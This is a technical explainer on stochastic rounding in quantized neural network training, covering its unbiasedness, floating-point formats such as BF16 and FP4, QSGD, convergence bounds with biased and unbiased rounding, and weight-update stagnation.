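# Unbiased stochastic rounding and convergence proofs for quantized neural network training

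## Rounding in neural network training

Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number. Statisticians call such a procedure unbiased. The method matters in machine learning because engineers now train neural networks in formats of 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, where rounding errors are large. Many proofs that such training converges (settles towards a solution) assume unbiased rounding.

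Training uses so few bits because short numbers take less memory and a processor can multiply more of them per second. NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip peaks at 800 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 1,600 trillion in 8-bit ones (Filip, 2025, *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited Precision Stochastic Rounding*). Every such format needs a quantizer, a function that maps a number to one of the values the format can represent.

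### Where a training step rounds

A neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and its weights are mostly the entries of those matrices. Training is a search for weights w that make a loss F(w) small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent repeats one update:

w ← w − α∇F(w)

The gradient ∇F(w) lists how fast the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate α sets how far the weights move. Computing the gradient exactly takes a pass over the entire data set, so stochastic gradient descent instead uses the gradient of the loss on a small random batch at each step. This batch gradient is noisy, but its average over the random choice of batch equals the full gradient. Training therefore contains unbiased noise even without rounding, and stochastic rounding is attractive in convergence proofs because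 its error can be treated as more noise of the same kind.

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output and loss; a backward pass, which computes the gradients layer by layer; and a weight update. Rounding occurs at four points in this process.

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its weights by its activations, the numbers it receives from the previous layer. To do this in 8 or 4 bits, the processor converts both to the short format. In the backward pass, each layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output from the next layer. The processor multiplies this gradient by the layer's activations to get the gradient for the weights, and by the layer's weights to get the gradient for the previous layer. Rounding the incoming gradient therefore affects both this layer's update and the gradients of every earlier layer.

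Rounding also affects the optimizer. Most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for each weight (the optimizer states), one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and move the weight by roughly α·m/√v. The usual rule for the squares is v ← 0.999v + 0.001g², where g is the new gradient. In BF16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, ordinary rounding turns 0.999v back into v, so the old average never decays. Even so, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, ran AdamW with every array in BF16 and found virtually no difference when they put the gradient and optimizer-state calculations back into high precision.

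The last rounding in a training step happens when the computer subtracts the update from the weight and stores the result in the format used in memory. An error here persists because the next step starts from the rounded weight, whereas an error in a forward-pass operand disappears when the next step makes a fresh copy. The common remedy is to accumulate updates in high-precision master weights and make low-precision copies of them for the forward and backward passes. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, a survey by El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), describes this arrangement as the standard assumption of mixed-precision training. The master weights may be in 32 bits, or in 16 when the rest of the computation runs in 8 or 4.

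### Round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding

Take a grid of evenly spaced values and write Δ for the gap between neighbours. This gap is the step size. (Books on optimization often use the same phrase for the learning rate, which is a different thing.)

Round-to-nearest sends x to the closest grid value. With ⌊·⌋ for rounding down to a whole number, the formula is

RN(x) = Δ·⌊x/Δ + ½⌋

The same input always gives the same output. This version differs from ordinary computer arithmetic only for inputs exactly halfway between two values, which it rounds up rather than to the neighbour with an even last digit.

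Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbours at random. Let a = Δ·⌊x/Δ⌋ be the grid value at or just below x, and let q = (x − a)/Δ be the fraction of the gap that x has covered. Then

SR(x) = a + Δ with probability q, and a with probability 1 − q

A number already on the grid has q = 0 and does not change. For any other number the average result is

q(a + Δ) + (1 − q)a = a + qΔ = x

Bias is the average rounded value minus the true value, so the bias of stochastic rounding is zero at every x. What it has instead is variance, the average squared distance of the result from its own mean. The result lands (1 − q)Δ above x with probability q and qΔ below x with probability 1 − q, which gives

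q(1 − q)²Δ² + (1 − q)q²Δ² = q(1 − q)Δ²

The variance is largest, at Δ²/4, when x lies halfway between two grid values.

When 0.3 is rounded to a whole number (Δ = 1, q = 0.3), round-to-nearest always returns 0, so its variance is zero and its bias is −0.3. Stochastic rounding returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.3 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For a single use, round-to-nearest is the better choice because its squared error is 0.09, less than half the 0.21 that stochastic rounding averages. Stochastic rounding cannot have a lower expected squared error for any input, since round-to-nearest always picks the closest grid value.

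Adding 0.3 a thousand times gives 300. If each 0.3 is first rounded to the nearest integer, the total is 0. Stochastic rounding, with a new random draw each time, gives 300 on average, with a typical error of about 14.5 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.21). Connolly, Higham and Mary proved a general version of this for sums and products of vectors and matrices in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*. With high probability, the error bound for stochastic rounding grows like √n with problem size n, while the worst-case bound for round-to-nearest grows like n. Individual errors can still be twice as big with stochastic rounding, because it may move a number by almost a full gap between representable values, while round-to-nearest moves it by at most half a gap.

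Adding uniform noise and then rounding to nearest gives the same distribution as stochastic rounding. Let v be uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and round x + v to nearest, written RN(x + v). With x = 0.3 and Δ = 1, the result is 1 exactly when v is at least 0.2, which happens with probability 0.3. For general x, the threshold is (½ − q)Δ. The values of v from there to Δ/2 make up a fraction q of the range, so the probability of rounding up is again q.

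Engineers call adding random noise before rounding dithering. Ozkara and colleagues convert the updated weight to 32 bits, add uniform noise to the digits that don't fit in BF16, and cut those digits off. Cutting them off rounds down, so the noise runs from 0 to Δ, the gap between neighboring BF16 values. This is equivalent to adding noise between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and rounding to nearest. Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022) surveyed software and hardware implementations in *Stochastic rounding* and found that almost all of them add random bits and truncate.

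### Unbiased over what?

Random rounding between two neighbours is unbiased only if the probability of choosing each one is proportional to the distance from the other. Some software for checking how sensitive a program is to rounding instead picks either neighbour with probability 1/2, regardless of distance. That rule rounds 0.3 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5 and the bias is +0.2.

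"Unbiased" also has a looser sense, which includes quantizers that no convergence proof could use. Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025), in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, point out that an average error of zero means little unless one states what is being averaged over. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, a quantizer that always rounds towards zero counts as unbiased, because its errors on negative and positive inputs cancel. Round-to-nearest meets a stricter condition, that the errors average to zero over inputs spread evenly between two neighbouring representable values. Between 0 and 1, for example, rounding 0.3 down gives an error of −0.3, which cancels the error of +0.3 from rounding 0.7 up.

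In convergence proofs, a quantizer Q is unbiased if E[Q(x)] = x for every x, where E is the average over the random draw with x held fixed. Round-to-nearest fails this condition at every x off the grid, except at midpoints when a fair coin flip breaks the tie. Holding x fixed matters in practice because errors that cancel across weights still leave each weight wrong. If one weight needs to move by 0.3 of the gap between grid values and another by 0.7, round-to-nearest leaves the first in place and moves the second by a full gap.

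During training, x is random because it depends on earlier batches and earlier roundings. The unbiasedness condition becomes E[Q(x) | x] = x, meaning that the new error averages zero given everything that happened before this rounding. Connolly and colleagues proved that stochastic rounding has this property through a whole sequence of operations, even though later errors depend on earlier ones. The proof assumes exact random draws. Hardware uses a finite number of random bits, and with few of them the property may hold only approximately.

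### Number formats and scale factors

The even grid above is a fixed-point format, in which the computer stores a whole number and multiplies it by a fixed Δ. With 16 bits and Δ = 1/256, for example, the format covers −128 to just under 128.

Floating-point formats space their values unevenly. Each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that select a power of two, and fraction bits that divide the interval up to the next power of two into equal parts. The gap Δ between neighboring values therefore doubles at every power of two. BF16 values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. The formulas for stochastic rounding still hold if Δ is the gap around x. The relative error, which is the rounding error divided by the size of the number, stays roughly constant. In BF16 it is at most about 0.4% for round-to-nearest and twice that for stochastic rounding, except for numbers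 too close to zero for the exponent bits to represent.

The names of the shorter formats give their bit counts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, an older word for the fraction).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Δ just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
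| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Hardly any number in a neural network is exactly one of these values, so FP4 depends on scale factors, which are shared multipliers that fit a block of values into the format's range. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, 16 values share one scale in E4M3. In MXFP4, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two.

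Suppose the largest entry in a block is 0.75. Dividing by a scale of 0.125 gives 6, the largest FP4 value. A small entry of 0.0125 in the same block becomes 0.1, which stochastic rounding turns into 0.5 with probability 0.2 and into 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the scale then gives 0.0625 or 0, with an average equal to the original 0.0125. The effective Δ near zero is 0.0625, five times the entry.

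One outlier affects the rounding of its whole block. If the largest entry were 7.5, the scale would have to be 1.25, and the gap near zero would grow to 0.625. MXFP4 has no scale of 1.25, so the choice is between 2, which widens the gap to 1, and 1, which leaves 7.5 above the top of the grid. Stochastic rounding is unbiased only within the range of the format, and with a scale of 1 the computer always clips 7.5 to 6.

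### Origins

Croci and colleagues trace stochastic rounding to numerical analysis, in a one-paragraph abstract that George Forsythe presented to the American Mathematical Society in 1949. Harry Huskey had noticed peculiar accumulations of rounding error while solving a simple system of differential equations on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and Forsythe proposed "random round-off" as a remedy. In a 1950 note, Forsythe described the method for a decimal machine, which is dithering in base ten. The machine adds a random digit in each position about to be dropped, and the number is rounded up if this produces a carry into the digits that are kept. The earliest hardware that Croci and colleagues found, a British machine described in 1951, rounded up or down with equal probability and so was biased.

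Stochastic rounding reached neural networks with *Probabilistic rounding in neural network learning with limited precision* (Höhfeld and Fahlman, 1992). In its experiments on small networks, learning tended to fail abruptly once weights or weight updates had fewer than about 13 bits. Probabilistic rounding, together with rescaling the numbers during training, reduced the requirement to around 7 bits.

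Interest in stochastic rounding was modest until 2015, when Suyog Gupta and colleagues used it to train deep networks in 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic with little or no loss of classification accuracy compared with 32-bit floating point. El Arar and colleagues list AI chips from Graphcore, AMD, NVIDIA and Google that now support it in hardware.

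## How convergence proofs use unbiased rounding

A convergence proof for gradient descent shows that each step lowers the loss on average, then adds up the steps. Unbiasedness matters mainly in one term of the proof, the product of the rounding error and the true gradient. If the error averages zero, so does this product, and rounding adds only noise, which a smaller learning rate can suppress.

### One step

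The usual assumption about the loss is smoothness, which means that the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. For a move from w to w′ this gives

F(w′) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖²

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The inner product is the change in loss predicted from the current slope, and the squared term limits how far the true loss can rise above that prediction.

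Let g be the batch gradient, and suppose the optimizer applies a rounded version of it, so that w′ = w − αQ(g). High-precision master weights store the result, so the subtraction adds no error of its own. Writing e = Q(g) − g for the rounding error,

F(w′) ≤ F(w) − α⟨∇F(w), g⟩ − α⟨∇F(w), e⟩ + (α²L/2)‖g + e‖²

The proof then averages over the random batch and the random rounding, holding w fixed. The batch gradient averages to ∇F(w), so −α⟨∇F(w), g⟩ becomes −α‖∇F(w)‖², which is the progress from the step. The rounding error term becomes −α⟨∇F(w), E[e]⟩. With unbiased rounding, E[e] = 0, so this term vanishes whatever the gradient is. With biased rounding, it vanishes only if the average error happens to be perpendicular to the gradient. If the average error points against the gradient, it cancels some or all of the progress.

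The proof uses unbiasedness again in the squared term, which expands to ‖g‖² + 2⟨g, e⟩ + ‖e‖². Given g, the error averages zero, so ⟨g, e⟩ does too. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the batch gradient and σ_Q² an upper limit on the average of ‖e‖². For any learning rate up to 1/L, the result is

E[F(w′)] ≤ F(w) − (α/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + (α²L/2)(σ² + σ_Q²)

Progress is proportional to the learning rate α and noise to α², so progress exceeds noise wherever the gradient is not zero, provided α is small enough. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) has a version of this inequality with an added bias term. This term is also proportional to α, so reducing α does not shrink it relative to progress.

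### Many steps

Apply the inequality to T steps in a row and add the results. The intermediate losses cancel, leaving the starting loss F(w₀) and the final loss, which cannot be lower than the minimum F_min. Dividing by αT/2 gives

average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² over the T steps ≤ 2(F(w₀) − F_min)/(αT) + αL(σ² + σ_Q²)

A small average gradient means that training has reached flat regions of the loss. Theorists usually call this convergence for neural networks, whose losses have many valleys. It doesn't imply that training found the best possible weights.

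The term with T in the denominator disappears as training goes on. The noise term αL(σ² + σ_Q²) does not, so it is an error floor, but halving the learning rate halves it. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the whole bound does as well. At the best such learning rate it equals

2√(2L(F(w₀) − F_min)(σ² + σ_Q²)/T)

The bound depends on the variances from rounding and batch sampling only through their sum. If rounding adds as much variance as batch sampling, reaching a given value of the bound takes twice as many steps, but rounding does not limit how small the gradient can get.

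A one-weight example shows how the error floor depends on the learning rate. Take F(w) = w²/2, whose gradient is w, and round the gradient to whole numbers with α = 0.1. At w = 0.35, stochastic rounding returns 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 otherwise, so the weight either falls by 0.1 or stays put. It eventually reaches 0.05, then hops between 0.05 and −0.05. A learning rate of 0.01 would bring it to within 0.01 of the minimum. Round-to-nearest always turns 0.35 into 0, so the weight stays at 0.35 whatever the learning rate.

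### How much noise

The argument needs a limit on the rounding noise, and most papers state one alongside unbiasedness:

E[Q(g)] = g and E‖Q(g) − g‖² ≤ ω‖g‖²

The number ω measures the rounding noise relative to the size of the vector. *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2021) uses the equivalent condition E‖Q(g)‖² ≤ ζ‖g‖², where ζ = 1 + ω. In the one-step inequality, this condition lowers the largest safe learning rate from 1/L to 1/((1 + ω)L) and turns the noise term into αL(1 + ω)σ². If the gradient comes from the full data set, σ² is zero and there is no floor, because the rounding noise shrinks with the gradient.

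Floating-point formats satisfy this condition over most of their range. Beznosikov and colleagues showed that stochastic rounding to powers of two has ω = 1/8. For x between neighbours a and 2a, the variance is (x − a)(2a − x), and its ratio to x² reaches a maximum of 1/8 at x = 4a/3. Adding fraction bits reduces ω quickly. In E4M3, the widest relative gap between neighbours, excluding the numbers closest to zero, is the gap between 1 and 1.125, for which their general formula gives ω of about 0.0035.

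A fixed grid has no finite ω. For x between 0 and Δ the variance is x(Δ − x), so an entry of size Δ/100 has a variance 99 times its own square, and this ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero. The variance does have an absolute bound. Each entry contributes at most Δ²/4, so a gradient with d entries has σ_Q² ≤ dΔ²/4. The proof still works, but its floor is αLdΔ²/4 even with full-data gradients, and it rises with the number of entries. The ratio of variance to squared size also grows without limit near zero in short floating-point formats, for example between 0 and 0.5 in FP4.

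### QSGD

An evenly spaced grid gives a relative bound if Δ is proportional to the length of the gradient. Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016) scaled Δ this way in *QSGD*, for training spread over several processors. Each processor computes a gradient from its own data and sends it to the others, and this communication can take up most of the running time. In their measurements, it took more than 80% of the training time for AlexNet, an image classifier, on 16 GPUs.

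Their quantizer takes a vector v with d entries and a number of levels s. It stochastically rounds each entry on a grid with spacing Δ = ‖v‖/s, keeping the sign. A processor then sends the length ‖v‖ once, in 32 bits, and a sign and a small whole number for each entry.

If v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and s = 2, the grid values are 0, 2.5 and 5. The entry 3 rounds to 5 with probability 0.2, and the entry 4 rounds to 5 with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each rounds to 2.5. The expected values are 3 and 4. The total variance is 6.25 × (0.16 + 0.24) = 2.5, a tenth of ‖v‖² = 25.

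For every vector, Alistarh and colleagues proved that the quantizer is unbiased and that

E‖Q(v) − v‖² ≤ min(d/s², √d/s)·‖v‖²

The proof starts from the variance of a single entry, q(1 − q)Δ², which is at most qΔ². Since q is at most 1, the total variance over the d entries is at most dΔ² = (d/s²)‖v‖². Also, q is the fractional part of |vᵢ|/Δ and so is at most |vᵢ|/Δ, which means the total is at most Δ times the sum of the |vᵢ|. That sum is at most √d‖v‖, which gives a second bound of (√d/s)‖v‖². The second bound is smaller for coarse grids, where s is below √d.

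The bound relates the number of bits sent per step to the number of training steps needed. With s = 1, every entry becomes 0 or ±‖v‖, most of them become 0, and a whole gradient takes roughly √d·log d bits, but training may need √d times as many steps. With s = √d, the message takes at most about 2.8 bits per entry on average and training needs at most twice as many steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 5.7 compared with 32-bit numbers.

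This analysis was influential because little of it concerns gradient descent itself. An unbiased rounding of an unbiased gradient is itself an unbiased gradient with more variance, so any theorem about gradient descent with noisy gradients applies once the larger variance is substituted. Alistarh and colleagues obtained guarantees for convex and non-convex losses this way, though their non-convex theorem keeps the learning rate near 1/L and so retains a noise floor. The shortcut doesn't cover every optimizer. SVRG, which uses an older gradient to cancel batch noise, requires updates of a particular form that rounding breaks, so Alistarh and colleagues had to prove its convergence separately. Tang, Li and Zou (2026), in *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization*, count QSGD among several early analyses that relied on an unbiased quantizer, which they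 call a "strong assumption".

In practice, Alistarh and colleagues rounded blocks of a few hundred entries separately, since the bound depends on the block size. They also scaled each block by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. For blocks of 512 entries at 4 bits, they put the bound at √512/2⁴, or about 1.41. ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, reached 74.76% accuracy on ImageNet with 4-bit gradients, against 74.68% with 32-bit gradients.

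However, the bound is a poor predictor of which settings will reduce accuracy. Using 4 bits with blocks of 8,192 entries makes the bound four times larger and lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.68 points. Accuracy fell by more than a point with 2 bits and blocks of 64, although the bound is smaller there.

### Averaging over workers and samples

When n processors (or workers) round their gradients with independent random draws, their errors partly cancel in the average. If worker i has error eᵢ, and every worker has the same bias b and the same variance V, then

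E‖(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n‖² = ‖b‖² + V/n

Suppose 100 workers each have a gradient entry of 0.3 and round it to a whole number. With stochastic rounding, the average of the rounded values is 0.3 in expectation, with a typical error of 0.046. With round-to-nearest, every worker sends 0, so the average is off by 0.3 however many workers there are. If the workers' entries fall on both sides of 0.5, some round-to-nearest errors cancel, but averaging does not remove any bias the workers share.

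Beznosikov and colleagues give the corresponding result for distributed gradient descent on strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least some μ > 0. With unbiased quantizers, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε grows like

(L/μ)(1 + ω/n)·log(1/ε)

With at least ω workers, rounding at most doubles this count. The method converges exactly if every worker's own gradient is zero at the solution. Otherwise it settles in a neighbourhood of the solution whose size also falls as 1/n. Beznosikov and colleagues also constructed a three-worker problem on which a biased compressor that keeps only the largest gradient entry makes the weights grow exponentially at every learning rate.

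Averaging over the samples in a batch can reduce rounding noise in the same way as averaging over workers. *Training with Fewer Bits* (Liu, Andronic and colleagues, 2025) analyses stochastic gradient descent in which the backward pass rounds activations and gradients separately for each of the b samples. Its bound has the same form as the one above, with a noise term of 2αL(σ² + σ_Q²)/b, where σ_Q² is now the rounding noise for one sample. The bound also has a floor from rounding the weights, which a larger batch does not reduce because all the samples share the same rounded weights.

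Removing one bit of precision doubles Δ and quadruples the rounding variance, so in theory a batch at most four times larger makes up for it. Liu and colleagues found that doubling the batch was roughly enough in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. With no fraction bits in the rounded numbers, accuracy was 21% at a batch size of 8 and 29% at 32. With two fraction bits, it was 26% at a batch size of 8. This is weak evidence about rounding, because a larger batch also reduces sampling noise, and accuracy rose with batch size in the two-bit format too. Their comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, is stronger evidence, because sampling noise falls with batch size under either rounding rule, but only the runs with stochastic rounding benefited from larger batches.

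### Long sums

Rounding errors can also cancel over time. They accumulate in each weight, which is the running total of its updates, and in each entry of a matrix product, which is a sum of many terms.

Connolly and colleagues derived their √n bound for stochastic rounding from the fact that each error has mean zero given all the earlier ones. A running total of such errors is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, if no step changes the total by more than c, then after n steps the total is within λc√n of its starting value with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2).

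When 0.3 is added a thousand times with stochastic rounding to whole numbers, each error is smaller than 1, so with λ = 3 the total is off by less than 95 with probability at least 97%. A deterministic rule such as round-to-nearest guarantees only that each error is at most ½, which allows a total error of 500. In this example, round-to-nearest loses 300.

In short formats, worst-case bounds quickly become useless. For a sum with round-to-nearest, the relative error bound passes 100% after about 256 terms in BF16 and 2,048 in FP16, beyond which it doesn't guarantee even one correct digit. The bound depends on how many roundings each value passes through. Filip and co-authors studied pairwise summation, which adds numbers in a tree so that each passes through only about log₂n additions. Its error bound grows like √(log₂n) with stochastic rounding and like log₂n in the deterministic worst case.

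This advantage depends on the data. Connolly and colleagues computed inner products of random vectors. When the entries were between 0 and 1, the running total only grew. In FP16, round-to-nearest began to lose new terms entirely after about 10,000 terms, while the error of stochastic rounding stayed within its √n bound. When the entries were between −1 and 1, neither error grew with vector length, and round-to-nearest was slightly more accurate. By analogy, stochastic rounding should help most for weights whose updates keep going in the same direction.

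### Conditions hidden in the assumption

A theorem that assumes an unbiased quantizer applies only if, among other conditions, no value lies outside the format's range, because clipping always moves a number towards zero. QSGD meets this condition by construction because it scales entries by the vector's Euclidean norm, which no entry can exceed in magnitude. Tang and colleagues don't need unbiasedness, but they still assume that no number is too large or too small for the format. Setting the grid spacing Δ from the largest entry also prevents clipping, though outliers then make the grid coarser.

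An implementation of stochastic rounding rounds up if the fraction q is at least as large as a random threshold. This happens with probability q only if the threshold is uniform between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) approximate such a threshold with 7 random bits and show that the remaining bias is at most Δ/256.

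Stochastic rounding must also draw a new random threshold at every step. An implementation that draws a threshold once and reuses it rounds deterministically for the rest of the run. Its error still averages zero over all possible thresholds, but an entry that stays at 0.3 rounds the same way every time.

Rounding can be unbiased for each entry and still produce correlated errors. To avoid generating a random number for every gradient entry, Wang and colleagues at Google let groups of entries share one threshold. They proved that each entry remains unbiased, but entries in a group tend to round in the same direction. The covariance between two of them can be as high as Δ²/4, compared with zero for independent draws. In the worst case, the sum of 1,000 such entries has 1,000 times the variance it would have with independent draws.

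They measured the effect by training a 12-layer language model for 2,000 steps with 8-bit gradients, averaging three runs per method.

| Gradient rounding | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (BF16 training) | 4.892 |
| Stochastic, a threshold for every entry | 4.929 |
| Stochastic, a threshold for every token | 5.055 |
| Round-to-nearest | 5.106 |
| Stochastic, a threshold for every training example | 6.239 |

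Every stochastic method in the table is unbiased up to the tiny error from 7-bit thresholds. But sharing a threshold across each token (a word or piece of a word) lost about 70% of the advantage over round-to-nearest, and sharing it across a whole training example was far worse than round-to-nearest. Subtracting each token's average rounding error from the gradient passed to earlier layers brought the loss for per-token thresholds back to 4.924, which suggests that the correlated noise was the cause. These are short runs of a small model, but the gaps are several times the variation between runs.

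Finally, the computation must use the rounded value linearly, only adding it to other numbers or multiplying it by numbers that don't depend on the same random draw. Wang and colleagues proved that stochastic rounding followed by any linear operation is unbiased. The backward pass is linear in the gradient it receives, so the gradient stays unbiased from layer to layer. It is unbiased relative to the forward pass that the computer ran, which may have used rounded weights and activations.

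Nonlinear operations on a rounded value can introduce bias even when the rounding itself is unbiased. Connolly and colleagues point out that the average of 1/X is not 1 divided by the average of X, so an algorithm that divides by a rounded result is biased. Squaring also introduces bias, since E[Q(g)²] = g² + q(1 − q)Δ², where q is the probability of rounding up and Δ is the grid spacing. This affects Adam, which squares every gradient. If the gradient is 0.3 and the grid is the whole numbers, the exact square is 0.09, but the square of the stochastically rounded gradient averages 0.3.

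## What goes wrong when rounding is biased

Biased rounding adds a term to the convergence bound that neither a smaller learning rate nor longer training removes. A bound only limits how badly training can go, so the extra term does not prove that training will fail. But some biased methods do fail. Their weights can get stuck far from the minimum or move steadily away from it.

### The bias term

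Write the gradient that the optimizer applies as ∇F(w) + b + n. Here b is the bias, and n is the combined noise from batches and rounding, which averages zero and has variance at most V. Averaging the smoothness inequality over the noise gives

E[F(w′)] ≤ F(w) − α⟨∇F(w), ∇F(w) + b⟩ + (α²L/2)(‖∇F(w) + b‖² + V)

If the learning rate α is at most 1/L, the factor α²L/2 in front of ‖∇F(w) + b‖² is at most α/2. Expanding the products, the two terms in ⟨∇F(w), b⟩ cancel, which leaves

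E[F(w′)] ≤ F(w) − (α/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + (α/2)‖b‖² + (α²L/2)V

Suppose the length of b never exceeds B. Summing over T steps and dividing by αT/2, as in the unbiased case, gives

average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² over the T steps ≤ 2(F(w₀) − F_min)/(αT) + αLV + B²

More steps shrink the first term and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second, but neither reduces B². *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) brings many assumptions about biased gradients into one framework, and its bound for non-convex losses includes a similar constant term.

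On an evenly spaced grid, round-to-nearest moves each gradient entry by at most Δ/2, so with d entries the squared bias B² is at most dΔ²/4. The variance of stochastic rounding has the same limit, but the convergence bound multiplies variance by αL and squared bias by 1. If αL is 0.01, the floor from stochastic rounding is 100 times lower.

Some biased gradients reach this floor. For example, the gradient of F(w) = w²/2 is w. If we add 0.1 to it at every step, gradient descent settles at w = −0.1, where the true gradient is −0.1 and its square is B². *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* gives a general version of this example, so no proof that uses only the size of the bias can lower the floor. Round-to-nearest can come arbitrarily close to its own floor on the same loss. With whole-number rounding, a weight just under 0.5 does not move, like the weight at 0.35 in the earlier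 example, and its squared gradient is just under Δ²/4.

Gradient noise can mask the effect of a small bias. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* includes an experiment on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant bias of 0.1 or 0.001. The smaller bias affected where training ended only in runs without gradient noise. The bias term dominates the bound once B² exceeds αLV, so a bias that makes no difference early in training may matter later as the learning rate α decays.

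### Why the bound is not a proof of failure

Some papers draw stronger conclusions. *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) says that deterministic rounding leads to "an irreducible error floor", which prevents convergence. Yet its own recipe, used to train a 7-billion-parameter language model mostly in 4 bits, rounds to nearest for all weights and for the activations in the forward pass. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) says that stochastic rounding "is not optional", because no amount of variance reduction removes the bias from deterministic rounding. But the theorem it cites for this is an upper bound for an unbiased compressor, and doesn't rule out that a biased one would also work.

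A bias does no lasting harm if it shrinks along with the gradient, since ‖b‖² then goes to zero as training converges. It can even help if it points downhill. In *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022) designed random rounding rules with a deliberate bias in the descent direction and proved that these typically speed up gradient descent on convex losses.

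Batch noise can also cancel the bias of round-to-nearest by acting as dithering. Suppose the full gradient is 0.3 and the batch gradients spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.8. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1 for the 30% of batches above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.3. Bell-shaped noise also works. With a standard deviation of half the gap between rounding levels, it leaves a bias of at most about 0.2% of that gap. The bias term in the bound is the bias left after averaging over batches, which can be far smaller than the error on any single batch.

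The bound can also hold when training diverges. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* gives the example of a loss that equals |w| outside the interval from −1 to 1 and curves smoothly inside it, with a bias of −2 in the gradient. For any weight above 1, the true gradient is 1 and the biased one is −1, so the weight rises by α at every step and the loss grows without limit. The squared true gradient stays at 1, below the bound's floor of B² = 4.

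### Stagnation

Stagnation means that weights stop changing because each update is so small that rounding removes it. In BF16, the next value above 1.0 is about 1.0078. If an update adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0, round-to-nearest returns the result to 1.0. The next step starts from 1.0 again, so repeating the update never changes the weight.

Stochastic rounding raises the weight to 1.0078 with probability 0.0001/0.0078, or about once in 78 steps. After 5,000 steps, exact arithmetic would put the weight at 1.5. Stochastic rounding gives the same value on average, with a typical error of about 0.06. The result is less reliable over shorter periods. After 78 steps, there is a 37% chance that the weight has not moved.

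The same happens to weights of any size, because the gap between BF16 values grows with the weight. Singh (2026) points out in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that a weight w loses every update smaller than |w|/512, which is half the narrowest possible gap. An update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. Updates this small are common in fine-tuning, and in Singh's runs on robot-control models, rounding erased at least 79% of updates to BF16 weights.

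High-precision master weights prevent this, even though the BF16 copies still hardly change from one step to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that, in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained with 32-bit master weights, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step. A BF16 copy changed only once its master weight had moved far enough, typically after many steps.

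Xia and colleagues worked out that gradient descent with round-to-nearest stagnates once no weight's update exceeds half the gap to the neighbouring value. If this is true of only some weights, those freeze while the others keep training. In their demonstration, which minimized (x − 1024)² in an 8-bit format equivalent to E5M2, the run stagnated from the eighth step onwards, although the format can represent 1024 exactly.

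At x = 768 the gradient is −512, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives an update of +51.2, which E5M2 rounds to 48. The sum, 816, lies between the E5M2 values 768 and 896 and is closer to 768, so x stays at 768. It is still 256 short of the minimum, on a steep part of the loss.

The bound also covers rounding of stored weights. If the rounding error is e, the new weight is w − αg + e = w − α(g − e/α), so the error has the same effect as adding a bias of −e/α to the gradient. When rounding removes the whole update, e = αg, and the resulting bias of −g cancels the gradient. A smaller learning rate α increases the maximum bias, because a rounding error of up to Δ/2 becomes a gradient bias of up to Δ/(2α).

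Ozkara and colleagues derived the corresponding bounds for Adam, for the case in which only the updated weights are rounded. With either rounding method, the bound has a floor that grows with Δ. Round-to-nearest doubles this part of the bound and adds another term:

√(1 − β₂)·d(RΔ + LΔ²)/α

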